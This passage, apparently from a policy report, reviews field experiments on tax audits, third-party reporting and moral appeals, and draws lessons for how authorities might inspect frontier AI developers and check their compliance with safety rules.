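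The experiment doesn't establish why most people with self-reported income weren't caught evading. The share caught levelled off at about 40 per cent, even among those with income that only they reported. A taxpayer who cared only about money would have hidden some of that income. The other 60 per cent may have been honest, overestimated the risk, or hidden income too well for the auditors to find. Audits detect only evasion that leaves some trace, so the 17.1 per cent is a minimum. The NBER summary attributes Denmark's low evasion more to third-party reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat. The audits support that explanation for wages and other recorded income, but can't settle whether it holds for unrecorded income, which is the better comparison for a developer's internal testing.

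### Warnings to taxpayers and firms

Minnesota had sent a similar warning in 1995 to people with business income as well as to employees. Coleman (1996) reported the results for the state's revenue department in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*. In January the department's commissioner wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers that officials would closely examine their next state and federal returns, and might also examine earlier years if they found irregularities. A control group twice as large received no letter.

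The department classed taxpayers as high risk if they had business or farm income and paid estimated tax, the instalments people owe when no employer withholds enough tax from their income. The table compares how much the amounts the letter group reported changed from 1993 to 1994 with how much the control group's changed.

| Taxpayers | Extra income reported | Extra state tax paid |
|---|---|---|
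| Low and middle income, all | $1,131 | $87 |
| Low and middle income, high risk | $2,004 | $186 |
| Low and middle income, low risk | $670 | $36 |
| High income (over $100,000) | −$1,945 | −$288 |

The high-risk group's extra payment was almost 10 per cent of its tax. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Christian, Slemrod and Blumenthal, 2001) found no statistically reliable effect among people who had no business or farm income and paid no estimated tax. The response was therefore concentrated among people with the most opportunity to evade, as in Denmark. The averages in the table overstate the statewide effect because the department oversampled high-risk and low-income people. Once Coleman corrected for this, the average gain in tax across low and middle incomes fell from $87 to $41.

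Firms resemble AI developers more closely than individual filers do. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2017), Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax agency to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that paid value added tax. Sales left paper invoices, but the agency could check them only by auditing. Some firms received a letter with only general information. The largest group received the same letter plus the usual penalty for evasion and the chance that the agency would audit that year's returns within three years.

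The economists calculated those numbers from random samples of 50 similar firms, so every letter was truthful, but the numbers differed by chance between comparable firms. The stated chance of an audit ranged from 2 to 25 per cent, and the stated penalty from 15 to 68 per cent of the evaded tax. If firms made the calculation that the standard model assumes, those that received higher numbers should have paid more tax.

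Firms that received the audit statistics paid 7.0 per cent more value added tax over the next year than firms that received the bland letter. If evasion of this tax in Uruguay is 26 per cent, as one estimate suggests, the audit statistics reduced it by about a quarter. Payments for earlier periods rose by more than a third, from only about $300 per firm, so some owners seem to have corrected old returns. In the second year the effect on payments halved, and Bérgolo and colleagues could no longer distinguish it from zero.

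Firms whose letters stated a 25 per cent chance of audit paid no more tax than firms whose letters stated a 2 per cent chance. The estimates rule out an increase in tax paid of more than about 0.4 per cent for each percentage point added to the stated chance. The economists' preferred version of the standard model, which they adjusted to match Uruguay's actual evasion rate, predicts an increase of 4.5 per cent per percentage point.

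In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no audit information put their chance of an audit at 40.7 per cent on average, when the true figure was 11.7 per cent. Firms that had received the statistics put it at 35.2 per cent. The letter had apparently increased compliance while lowering the perceived chance of an audit. Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that the mention of audits frightened owners, who then gave little thought to the odds.

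The survey evidence is weaker than the tax records. It rests on about 500 answers, and many respondents without audit information chose exactly 50 per cent, which people sometimes do when they have no idea. Leaving those answers out lowers the average to 34.1 per cent, which is still about three times the true figure.

Another part of the experiment fits the Danish results better. The agency told some firms in a separate high-risk group that they had a 25 per cent chance of being audited the next year, and told others 50 per cent. Firms facing the higher chance paid roughly 5 per cent more, but the difference could easily be due to luck. Owners may not distinguish between small chances but still react when an audit becomes likely. If so, an AI regulator with few inspectors could improve compliance somewhat by announcing inspections. The gain would probably fade within a year or two if no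 inspections followed, and a developer whose lawyers follow the regulator's record closely might not react at all.

### How long the effect of an audit lasts

An actual audit changes behaviour for longer than a letter does. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019) followed British taxpayers selected for random audits between the 1998/99 and 2008/09 tax years. The programme covered more than 53,000 returns from people who must file their own, such as the self-employed, landlords and company directors. Local teams did not carry out about a third of the audits, mostly because they lacked staff. The economists therefore compared everyone selected with similar people who were not selected, and scaled up the difference to estimate the effect of an actual audit.

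Auditors found that 36 per cent of these taxpayers had underpaid, by £2,314 on average. The average across all audits, including those that found nothing, was £826. Over the next five years, an audited taxpayer reported a further £1,230 in tax, about 1.5 times that £826. The effect peaked after two years, partly because many people had filed their next return before the audit began. It had almost vanished by the eighth year. In the published version of the study (2023), the change in reporting accounts for 60 to 65 per cent of the total revenue from an audit.

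Only people whom auditors had found in error changed their reporting, and they did so whether or not they paid a penalty. The effect on reported pension income was still 80 per cent of its peak after six years, while the effect on self-employment income and dividends was close to zero after three. Advani and colleagues argue that audits work because the agency learns what someone really earns. A pension hardly changes from year to year, so a later understatement would stand out, whereas a self-employed person can blame a bad year. If audits worked by frightening people, the effect should have faded at the same speed for every kind of income.

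The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The estimates for separate kinds of income are imprecise, so the economists also compared them within the same person's returns. The more volatile income returned to its old pattern faster in eight of ten comparisons, a result that chance would produce about 5 per cent of the time. If the explanation is right, an audit of an AI developer would have lasting effects on practices that change slowly, such as who may copy the model weights or how staff log incidents. Dangerous-capability tests change with each model, so an inspector could compare little of them with last year's audit.

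American results point to an even longer effect. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) used random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and followed taxpayers for 14 years. The extra tax people paid in later years had a present value 3.2 times what the audit itself had collected. Boning and colleagues note that earlier studies, including those in Denmark and Britain, found yearly effects of 20 to 35 per cent of the initial revenue. The American yearly effects are similar, so the total is higher largely because they last longer.

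The results again differ for wages and self-employment income. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, an Italian study, cites research by Jason DeBacker and other economists on American audits. They found that an audit raised reported wages by 0.4 per cent and reported self-employment income by 7.5 per cent over three years.

A tax agency that judged its audits only by the money they recovered immediately would carry out too few of them. Similarly, a safety regulator that counted only the violations its inspectors found would carry out too few inspections. However, in all these long-run results, economists could see only what people reported in later years, not what they earned, because the agencies re-audited too few of them. Some taxpayers may have declared more of the income that auditors had discovered but evaded tax in other ways instead.

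### Large and sophisticated taxpayers

Frontier developers resemble rich individuals and large corporations more than they resemble ordinary taxpayers, because they have legal departments, outside advisers and a great deal to gain. The evidence on the wealthy and large corporations is thinner and less encouraging.

In Minnesota, people with incomes above $100,000 did not respond to a letter threatening an audit as others did. Their average change in tax is almost meaningless because there were only 582 of them, including the control group, and a few very large swings in income dominated the average. In a test that ranks taxpayers, and so ignores the size of extreme swings, the letter modestly reduced the tax they reported. But 21 per cent of the letter group declared additions to their taxable income, such as interest on other states' bonds, compared with 13 per cent of the control group.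 Coleman called the reaction mixed, while Christian and colleagues wrote more strongly that the group's reported tax liability "fell sharply".

In an earlier working paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), the same three economists suggested that wealthy taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation and their return as the opening offer. A taxpayer who expects the auditor to miss some items and concede others does better by reporting a low figure. A suspiciously low figure might normally attract an audit, but that risk disappears once the audit is certain. An AI developer facing a yearly audit, as large developers will in Illinois from 2028, could similarly adopt the narrowest reading of its safety framework, describe itself as compliant and leave the auditor to argue for a stricter reading. The Minnesota sample is too small to establish that rich taxpayers behave like this,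 but the mechanism requires only that people expect the audit to be imperfect.

Boning and colleagues found that in-person audits of Americans in the top 0.1 per cent of incomes brought in $6.29 for every dollar spent, compared with 96 cents for those in the bottom half. The top earners' audits took 65 hours on average, against 28 hours in the bottom half, and cost about three times as much. The later effect on taxpayers' behaviour looked similar across the income distribution, but the estimates for the top 1 per cent were too imprecise to confirm this.

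An earlier American study concluded that audits did not deter the top fifth of earners. Boning and colleagues traced this result to a statistical error. People with very high incomes in one year tend to earn less in later years even without an audit, and the earlier study attributed part of that decline to the audit. A regulator could make the same mistake if it inspects an AI developer after an unusually bad year for incidents, because the next year will probably look better even if the inspection achieved nothing.

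Random audits also miss much of the tax evasion by people with the highest incomes. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, John Guyton and colleagues (2021) compared the results of American random audits with information from targeted enforcement. They found that random audits failed to detect most evasion through offshore accounts and through pass-through businesses, whose owners pay tax on the profits in their own returns. After correcting for this, they estimated that the top 1 per cent fail to report more than 20 per cent of their true income, including about 6 percentage points from sophisticated evasion that random audits don't detect.

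Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people can pay a fixed cost to hide income better. Rich people have more income to protect and face more frequent audits, so they are the most likely to pay it. More frequent audits can therefore lead more people to hide income this way, which makes each audit less likely to find anything. An AI developer could do something comparable by discussing worrying test results only in conversation, leaving no written record, though its staff would all have to keep quiet.

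Corporations may also respond to the timing of audits. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, Jason DeBacker and colleagues (2015) found that after an IRS audit, American corporations became gradually more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years and then sharply less so. They interpret this as a strategic response by companies that think another audit is unlikely for a while after the last one, and revise that judgement as time passes.

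Laboratory experiments with students have produced a similar drop in compliance straight after an audit. Researchers call it the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed that no shell would land in the same place twice. Advani and colleagues found no sign of it among British taxpayers. Corporations may respond differently because they employ specialists to track the agency's habits. But the IRS chooses which corporations to audit, so the audited companies may have behaved differently from the others even without an audit. Much aggressive tax planning is also legal, so it isn't noncompliance. The corporate result is still a reason to avoid inspecting AI developers at long, predictable intervals.

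The Uruguayan experiment can't fill the gap, because Bérgolo and colleagues left out the largest firms. They did so partly because a letter might never reach the person who decides how much tax to pay. Similarly, the person who receives a warning at a large AI developer may have no say over whether a model ships on time.

### Measuring violations among ten firms

In the years that Advani and colleagues studied, the British tax agency audited about 0.04 per cent of self-assessment taxpayers at random each year and 2.8 per cent because their returns or other intelligence suggested a risk. Only the random audits show how common violations are among taxpayers overall, because a high rate among the targeted cases may just mean that inspectors are good at choosing whom to audit.

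The British agency learned from these audits that about a third of these taxpayers underpay, most of them by small amounts. Advani (2020), in *Who does and doesn't pay taxes?*, used the audits to calculate that 2 per cent of taxpayers account for half of all under-reporting. An agency can also use random audits to test the warning signs it relies on to pick cases. If the cases it picks turn out no worse than the random ones, those signs don't help it find underpayment, and the random cases may reveal better signs.

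Most of what randomised tax audits can show depends on having large numbers of taxpayers, and there are perhaps ten frontier developers. If three of the ten are breaking a rule and an authority audits three companies at random, there is a 29 per cent chance that it will miss all the violators. If five are breaking the rule, the chance is still 8 per cent. The authority could therefore learn little about the industry from a good result in such a small sample.

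Testing whether a warning works would be harder still. The Minnesota department calculated that it needed about 1,600 taxpayers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent rise in tax payments. With only ten developers, chance alone could produce what looks like an enormous effect. If five of them would comply with or without a warning, and an authority warned five of the ten at random, the warned group would include at least four of the five compliers about one time in ten. Repeating the test every year would help less than it seems, because the same companies would take part each time.

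The unwarned companies would also hear about the warning. A St. Paul newspaper reported on the Minnesota letters within weeks, and the Associated Press spread the story. Minnesota had almost two million taxpayers, and most of the control group may still have ignored the news. But ten AI developers with overlapping investors, lawyers and former employees would all know within days, leaving no group unaware of the warning for comparison.

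An authority could avoid the sampling problem by auditing all ten companies. It would then know, rather than estimate, how many violations its auditors could find. But it would not learn how developers behave when they don't expect an audit. The Danish agency could observe this in taxpayers because they filed their returns before they knew that anyone would check them.

Random selection could restore some of that surprise if the authority applied it inside each company. A large developer produces thousands of records of tests, access to model weights and incidents. An inspector could wait until the end of the year and then draw 100 of them by lot, so staff could not know in advance which records to tidy up. If staff had skipped a required step in 5 per cent of the records, and the inspector could recognise the omission, the inspector would find at least one such record more than 99 per cent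 of the time. The result would apply only to that developer. The inspector would also have to draw from a list that the developer had compiled, which would leave out any test that nobody logged.

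## Tax data on third-party reporting

Tax agencies have records of most income from sources other than the taxpayer. American employers and banks, for example, send the IRS statements of the wages and interest they have paid. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) reports that Chile's tax agency writes to the roughly 50,000 taxpayers a year whose returns differ most from outside figures, and holds back any refund until they explain or correct the discrepancies.

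Workers also get a copy of the employer's statement. *The Federal Tax Gap* (McDermott, 2023), a report for the US Congress, notes that this copy prevents honest mistakes as well as discouraging fraud, because it tells people what they earned. American employers also withhold tax from each paycheck and send it to the government. To gain from hiding wages, a worker would have to ask for a refund of money that the IRS already holds.

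### Misreporting rates in the United States

The IRS sorts income by how much outsiders report about it. Risler, Fieman and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, give these annual averages:

| What outsiders report | Main kinds of income | Share misreported | Tax lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, plus withholding | Wages, salaries and tips | 1% | $7 billion |
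| Substantial reporting | Pensions, interest, dividends, state benefits | 6% | $15 billion |
| Some reporting | Partnership income, capital gains | 15% | $43 billion |
| Little or no reporting | Profits of one-owner businesses, farm income, rents | 55% | $126 billion |

The share misreported is a net figure, so overstated income is subtracted from understated income. Suppose one trader should declare a $10,000 profit but declares $4,000, and another should declare a $2,000 loss but declares a $5,000 loss. Together they have understated their income by $9,000. The IRS divides this by $12,000, the sum of the true amounts with minus signs ignored, and gets 75 per cent.

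These estimates begin with audits of a random sample of individual returns, normally about 14,000 a year. Examiners compare each return with the third-party statements, and they always audit certain items that no statement can confirm. If a simple return matches the statements and nothing seems to be missing, the IRS doesn't contact the taxpayer. The audits could therefore miss an employee's undeclared cash earnings.

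Auditors also miss a lot of hidden income in the returns they examine. In a 1976 study, IRS auditors worked without the outside statements, and the agency later compared their findings with those statements. For every dollar of hidden income on the statements that the auditors found, they missed another $2.28. The IRS now estimates missed income by comparing examiners with one another. In McDermott's simplified example, if some examiners find that people hide 5 per cent of a certain kind of income and others find 10 per cent in similar cases, the agency assumes that the true rate is 10 per cent.

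According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the adjustment raises the estimate of income tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and the estimate for one-owner businesses from $34 billion to $80 billion. If those estimates are right, even a thorough audit uncovers only about 43 per cent of the tax these owners underreport. The 17.1 per cent that auditors found in Denmark had no such adjustment, which is partly why the American figure is so much higher.

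The adjusted figures could be too low or too high. They are too low if all examiners miss the same kind of misreporting. In an IRS trial on returns with income above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different issues from the examiners who normally carry out the random audits. The figures are too high if examiners wrongly accuse people, because the adjustment multiplies those mistakes and the IRS doesn't correct for findings that taxpayers later overturn on appeal. Without the adjustment, a rough calculation from the same figures lowers misreporting by one-owner businesses from 57 per cent to about 36 per cent, which is still far above the 1 per cent for wages.

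We can't attribute the whole difference between misreporting rates of 55 and 1 per cent to outside reporting. People who want to hide income may choose to work for themselves. Business profits are also harder to calculate than wages, and the IRS can't reliably separate errors from evasion. GAO found that 7.5 per cent of people with one-owner businesses had declared too much, probably by mistake. Governments also tend to require reports where good records already exist, as in banks and large companies, and where income might be hard to hide anyway. Comparing the 1 and 6 per cent rates doesn't isolate the effect of withholding either, because wages differ from pensions and dividends in other ways.

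### Evidence from Chile and São Paulo

Pomeranz came closer to showing cause and effect by comparing different sales by the same firm. In Chile, a firm owes 19 per cent value added tax on its sales, minus the tax on its purchases. Suppose a workshop sells a table to a shop for 100,000 pesos and the shop sells it to a customer for 150,000. The shop owes 28,500 pesos, but can subtract 19,000 if it has the workshop's receipt. It therefore insists on a receipt, which also documents the workshop's sale. The customer can't deduct anything, so has no such reason to ask for one.

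In an experiment that began in late 2008, the Chilean tax agency wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, warning that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,600 firms received no letter. The warning raised the median monthly tax payment by 7.6 per cent over four months, and the effect faded after about 15 months. A letter about the agency's website made no measurable difference.

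Among 133,156 firms that sold to both consumers and other firms, Pomeranz found that the warning raised the chance that a firm reported higher consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other firms, the increase was 0.12 points, which could easily be due to chance. Auditors can catch a hidden sale more easily if the buyer's books record it, so if firms had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the warning should have made them correct their reported sales to other firms more. Firms apparently had little to correct where a buyer held a receipt, even though most Chilean buyers kept their records in handwritten books that the agency saw only during an audit.

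Both figures come from the same firms, so differences in honesty between firms can't explain the gap, as they might in the American data. However, the agency randomised the warning but not the receipts, so consumer sales may differ in other ways, such as how often people pay in cash. The percentages also count firms that exceeded the previous year's figure, so they don't measure how much money firms had been hiding.

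A second experiment showed how receipts affect compliance. The agency chose 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and told a random half that they would be audited. After administrative delays and a large earthquake, it audited 27 per cent of the firms and identified 2,829 of their trading partners. Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more tax than a year earlier, while the firms' customers didn't change. Pomeranz's explanation is that the warned firms began demanding receipts, which forced their suppliers to declare the sales. If general talk about audits had caused the change, it would have affected customers too. The right to deduct purchases had not been enough to make these firms comply before the warning, so the effect of receipts depended on a credible threat that someone would check them.

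*Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) studies a scheme that the Brazilian state of São Paulo began in October 2007 to encourage consumers to ask for receipts. A customer who gave a taxpayer number at the till received a share of the tax the shop paid, worth about 1 per cent of the purchase on average. Every $50 of spending also earned a ticket in a monthly lottery. Customers could check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it hadn't. By the end of 2011, 13 million people had opened accounts and customers had filed over a million complaints.

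Naritomi compared retailers with wholesalers, who sell mostly to other firms, before and after the scheme began. The two groups' reported revenue had followed almost the same path since 2004. Over the next four years, the scheme raised retailers' reported revenue by about 21 per cent. Some consumers also collected receipts from wholesalers, so the true effect may be larger. But the scheme was not randomly assigned, and a boom in consumer spending that helped retailers more than wholesalers would produce a similar pattern.

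How much evasion remained depends on how much there was at the start. São Paulo's finance secretary said that retailers evaded tax on about 60 per cent of their sales. If so, a 21 per cent increase would bring reported sales from 40 to about 48 per cent of the true total, and shops would still be hiding more than half. In a World Bank survey, Brazilian firms estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of sales in their line of business went unreported. If shops were hiding 25 per cent at the start, the same increase would leave about 9 per cent hidden.

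A shop could defeat the scheme by offering customers a discount to go without a receipt, but every customer who heard the offer would know about the evasion. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the shop, the risk of exposure is 1 per cent with ten customers and 63 per cent with a thousand. Consistent with this, the effect was larger in sectors with many different customers and in sectors with many small sales. After a first complaint, firms reported 7 per cent more receipts and 3 per cent more revenue.

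Shops also claimed more expenses, which offset part of the extra revenue. Naritomi still estimates, from sectors with usable tax data, that the scheme increased the tax firms declared by 25.9 per cent, or 9.3 per cent after subtracting the rewards the state paid.

### Ecuador and the shift to unrecorded costs

When companies in Ecuador corrected their tax returns to show more revenue, they also reported extra costs that offset almost all of the increase. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines almost 8,000 notices that the country's tax agency emailed to companies in 2011 and 2012. Each notice asked a company to correct an earlier return on which it had reported less revenue than its customers, banks and other outsiders had recorded.

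Between 11 and 19 per cent of the companies sent one, depending on the year of the return. Some notices never arrived, and the agency could legally prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it by hand, which was expensive. Most companies therefore risked little by doing nothing, even though the agency had already found the discrepancy.

Companies that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for every dollar of discrepancy when the notice gave the total reported by outsiders, and 36 cents when it mentioned a discrepancy but gave no figure. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. A company told of a $100,000 discrepancy would typically declare another $93,000 of revenue and about $89,000 of costs, which leaves less than $4,000 of extra taxable profit.

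Companies most often raised the item "Other Administrative Costs". The agency had outside records of only some costs, so it would have needed a full audit to establish whether the rest were real. Carrillo and colleagues had no randomly chosen comparison group, but companies that received no notice hardly ever corrected old returns, so the notices almost certainly caused the changes. The business years in question were already over, so companies could change only what they reported.

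Some of the added costs may have been genuine. Ecuador's tax agency looked for companies with suspiciously low profits relative to revenue, which gave companies that hid sales a reason to leave out real costs too. About 26 per cent of all company returns listed lower costs than third parties had reported. A company forced by a notice to reveal its sales could then claim the missing costs. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that companies were merely correcting honest mistakes, partly because 28 per cent of those notified had originally reported no revenue at all. Whether the new costs were real or invented, checking only revenue against third-party reports hardly increased the tax companies owed.

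Evasion tends to move to whatever nobody records. Carrillo and colleagues cite a similar case in the Philippines, where a crackdown on one way of avoiding customs duty led importers to use another. São Paulo probably kept more of its gain because it was enforcing a value added tax. Under that tax, a cost that one firm claims should appear as a sale in another firm's books, so false costs are harder to invent. GAO suggests that the US Congress could require businesses to report what they pay each other. Judging by Ecuador, businesses would probably offset some of the newly reported revenue by claiming more deductions.

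AI developers could respond to safety rules in the same way. If outside evaluators told an authority which tests a developer had run, the developer could run all the tests they report on and put less effort into the ones it conducted alone. The damage would probably be smaller than in Ecuador, because an invented dollar of costs cancels a dollar of revenue, while careless work on one safety test doesn't undo the benefit of another. An authority that added outside records for one duty would still need to check related duties that have none.

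### When a third-party report is useful

An outsider's report is a check only if the outsider has independent records. A bank knows how much interest it paid because it keeps accounts for its own purposes, and Americans misreport only 4 per cent of their interest income. If the bank just repeated what the taxpayer told it, its report would match the tax return even if the return were false. The duty to report AI incidents that harm outsiders could meet this condition, since a victim such as Hugging Face has its own server logs.

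The third party must also have no reason to help hide the truth. Chilean firms want their purchases on record, even when their suppliers would rather leave the sales out. Employers and workers, however, can both gain from understating wages. If the employer pays part of the wage in cash, its report and the worker's tax return can agree and both be false. *Detecting envelope wages with e-billing information* (2023) compared the spending of private and public employees in Ecuador who reported similar incomes, and estimated that the private employees underreported theirs by 7 to 9 per cent. The gap was smaller in firms with more employees, where hiding wages is riskier and harder. Among the AI duties, the EU's requirement to give documentation to companies that build on a model fits this condition well, because those companies need the documents to be complete. An auditor in Illinois fits it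 less well, because the developer pays its fee.

Matching also requires a fact that both sides would record in the same way, such as total revenue. More than a third of the Ecuadorian companies that sent a corrected return after learning the agency's revenue figure adopted it exactly. Nobody else records a company's "Other Administrative Costs", so the agency can't match them. An authority could match the date of an AI incident or the use of an external evaluator, but not whether a developer's internal tests were thorough enough.

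Finally, someone has to compare the records and act on the result. Ecuador had collected digital records of sales between firms since 2007, but before 2011 it used them only in special cases, such as audits of large companies. In 2009 and 2010, 24 per cent of the returns from companies with outside records still reported less revenue than those records showed. Incident reporting in California could meet this condition if the Office of Emergency Services routinely compared the public's reports with developers' reports.

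## Field experiments on norms and moral appeals

Third-party reporting explains why people declare income that the tax agency already knows about, but not why they declare income that nobody else has recorded, as some of the Danes whom auditors didn't catch evading presumably did. Mascagni (2016), in *From the Lab to the Field*, argues that coercion alone can't explain how much tax people pay, since most countries lack the capacity to audit large numbers of taxpayers. If conscience or professional standards account for the rest, they might also lead AI developers to follow safety rules that no outsider can check.

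Economists call these other motives for paying tax "tax morale". Luttmer and Singhal (2014), in *Tax Morale*, use the term broadly to cover intrinsic motivation, reciprocity towards the state, peer influence, lasting cultural differences, and mistakes such as overestimating the chance of an audit. Overestimating that chance isn't a norm, and the mistake would disappear once people learned the true odds.

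The motives that count as norms differ in how well they hold up when violations are hard to detect. Conscience and reciprocity don't depend on who is watching, though someone who pays taxes in return for good public services may stop if the services get worse. People who care about fairness may comply only while they think officials treat everyone alike. Those who imitate their peers have to guess what the peers do in private, and may guess wrongly. Fear of shame weakens as detection seems less likely, much as fear of a fine does.

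### A church tax that nobody enforced

In one metropolitan area of Bavaria, Protestants with incomes above about €8,000 owe their local church district between €5 and €100 a year. The district sends a letter each May, and members work out their own tax. The district may legally check their payments against state income tax records, which would expose every underpayment, but until 2012 it had never done so. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, used this tax to study how people behave when they have no penalty to fear. The researchers had access to the state's records, so they knew what each member owed.

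The working paper of the same name by Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) gives the detailed results. Of 2,532 people who received the usual letter in 2012, 20.9 per cent paid at least what they owed, including 9.3 per cent who paid more. Another 6.4 per cent paid only part of what they owed, and 72.8 per cent paid nothing. People rarely changed their behaviour from year to year. Those who underpaid in 2011 had also underpaid in an average of 2.8 of the previous three years.

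Mistaken fear of an audit explains very little of the members' compliance. The district told one randomly chosen group that there would be no audits, and this raised underpayment in that group by less than a percentage point.

Many of those who paid anything paid exactly what the law required. Dwenger and colleagues attribute this to a sense of duty to obey the law. Generosity alone would have spread payments more evenly. Guilt about underpaying would explain why few people paid slightly less than they owed, but not why few paid slightly more.

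The 21 per cent may overstate or understate how much people obey from conscience in general. It could be too high because members who resent the tax can leave the church, although only about 1 per cent do so each year. But most parish income comes from a much larger church tax that the state collects, and some members may feel they have already paid, which would make the figure too low. Obeying also cost members no more than €100 a year, whereas delaying a model by a month could cost an AI developer millions.

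The district sent different versions of the letter to randomly chosen groups. The table covers people who had underpaid the year before and gives the share who then paid more than their own earlier average.

| What the district changed | Compared with | Paid more, comparison letter | Paid more, changed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened and simplified the letter | Usual letter | 6.1% | 10.1% |
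| Added that there would be no audits | Simplified letter | 10.5% | 9.3% (may be chance) |
| Added a 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of an audit | Letter ruling out audits | 9.0% | 11.7% |
| Added a chance of public thanks or a cash prize | Simplified letter | 10.5% | 8.9% |

In a field experiment on tax compliance in Germany, simplifying the letter sent to taxpayers improved compliance more than threatening audits did. The simplified letter also highlighted the legal obligation to pay, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, so a stronger emphasis on the law may explain part of the improvement. AI developers have less need of a simpler letter because they have lawyers to read their obligations.

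After the audit threats, nearly nine in ten of the earlier underpayers still paid no more than before. A 50 per cent chance of an audit had no more effect than a 10 per cent chance, which resembles the result in Uruguay. Members had good reason to doubt the threat, since the district had never carried out an audit, and the sums at stake were small. Developers could likewise doubt an AI authority when it announces its first inspections.

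Another version tied the threat to the amount paid. The district said it would audit half of those who paid €10 or less and nobody who paid more. The share of earlier underpayers who paid more than €10 rose from 8.4 to 11.9 per cent, and many of them paid just above the limit. The threat was a cheap way to raise payments, but it encouraged people to pay enough to avoid an audit rather than what they owed. If an AI regulator announced that a certain number of incident reports would prompt an inspection, developers would have a similar reason to stay below that number.

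Rewards had opposite effects on people who had previously underpaid and people who had paid more than they owed. The district entered anyone who paid at least €5 in a random draw for public thanks in local newspapers, a cash prize or both. Earlier underpayers became less likely to raise their payments. Among people who had paid more than they owed the year before, the share increasing their payments rose from 8.6 to about 12.7 per cent, though this estimate is imprecise. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that a reward makes a legal duty look voluntary, which encourages generous people and gives everyone else an excuse. Public praise for AI developers that go beyond the law could have the same drawback if it led others to regard the legal minimum as optional.

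### Letters about duty and what other people do

The church district also sent some members a sentence about the average payment, and others a reminder that the tax funds their parish. Dwenger and colleagues report in their *Supplemental Material for Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2015) that neither message had much effect overall. They found weak signs that both messages led people who already overpaid to give more.

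Minnesota got a similar result in 1995, when it tested two moral appeals alongside its audit threat. One letter said that taxes pay for valuable public services, and the other said that most taxpayers comply. *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) found no detectable overall effect from either letter.

*The Behavioralist as Tax Collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017) reports a different result. In two trials run with the British tax agency, reminders went to more than 200,000 people whose tax was overdue. Adding a sentence such as "Nine out of ten people pay their tax on time" made recipients pay faster.

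The British taxpayers had debts that the agency already knew about, whereas the Minnesota letters asked people to be honest about income that the state might never discover. Someone who pays a known debt late gains only time and often expects to pay eventually. People who hide income hope never to pay tax on it, and confessing may invite questions about earlier years. A developer that has missed the deadline for publishing its safety framework is like the late payer, and a reminder that its competitors have published theirs might well work, but a developer that has secretly skipped a test is more like a taxpayer with hidden income.

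*A Field Experiment on Moral Suasion and Tax Compliance* (2012) tested the effect of a moral appeal on hidden tax liabilities. The fiscal commissioner of a Swiss commune signed a letter appealing to taxpayers' sense of duty, and the researchers had full access to the commune's audits. The results differed between undeclared income and excessive deductions, but overall they agreed with earlier research, most of which had found that such appeals had little effect.

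*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combined the results of dozens of randomised trials of letters and other messages from tax agencies. About 25 per cent of taxpayers who were sent nothing complied. A plain reminder raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Adding a moral or similar message to the reminder raised it by a further 1.4 points, to about 29 per cent, while adding a warning about audits or penalties instead raised it by a further 3.2 points, to about 31 per cent.

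These averages reflect late payment more than concealment. In the 2024 version of Antinyan and Asatryan's analysis, more than half of the 270 main estimates come from people who had already missed a deadline, and the messages worked better on them than on taxpayers in general. About a third of the estimates behind the 1.4-point average come from miscellaneous messages, such as instructions for filing a return, rather than moral ones. Appeals to public services, to what most people do and to moral duty all had smaller effects than warnings, and none of the three clearly outperformed the others.

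Even a gain of 1.4 points may be too high an estimate. Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers report favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. They cite DellaVigna and Linos, who studied many kinds of nudges and found that the average effect in trials by government nudge units was about a sixth of that in academic trials, largely because of such selective reporting. The 2020 version of *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, based on 45 trials, had concluded that moral messages were on average no more effective than a neutral letter.

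In their 2024 summary for policymakers, Antinyan and Asatryan note that the effects last only a couple of months. They offer two explanations for why warnings work better than moral appeals. People may care more about money than morality, or they may care a great deal about morality but have long-held convictions that one letter can't change. The church tax gives some support to the second explanation, since a fifth of members paid in full without any threat, yet moral messages persuaded hardly anyone else.

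A large change in the rules can shift norms even when a letter can't. Dwenger and colleagues cite research by Besley, Jensen and Persson on Britain's poll tax, an unpopular and short-lived local tax. Non-compliance jumped when the government introduced it, and compliance with local property taxes remained weaker long after the government had replaced it. AI developers that think a safety rule is pointless or unfairly applied might become less willing to obey better rules later. But the poll tax was also a heavy burden on many poor households, so hardship may explain part of the non-payment.

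### Shaming people who owe tax

Governments can also try to make non-compliance embarrassing. For *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2018) sent letters to 34,334 people in three American states who together owed about half a billion dollars in taxes. They randomly varied how much the letters emphasized financial penalties, the public visibility of the debt, and other people's debts.

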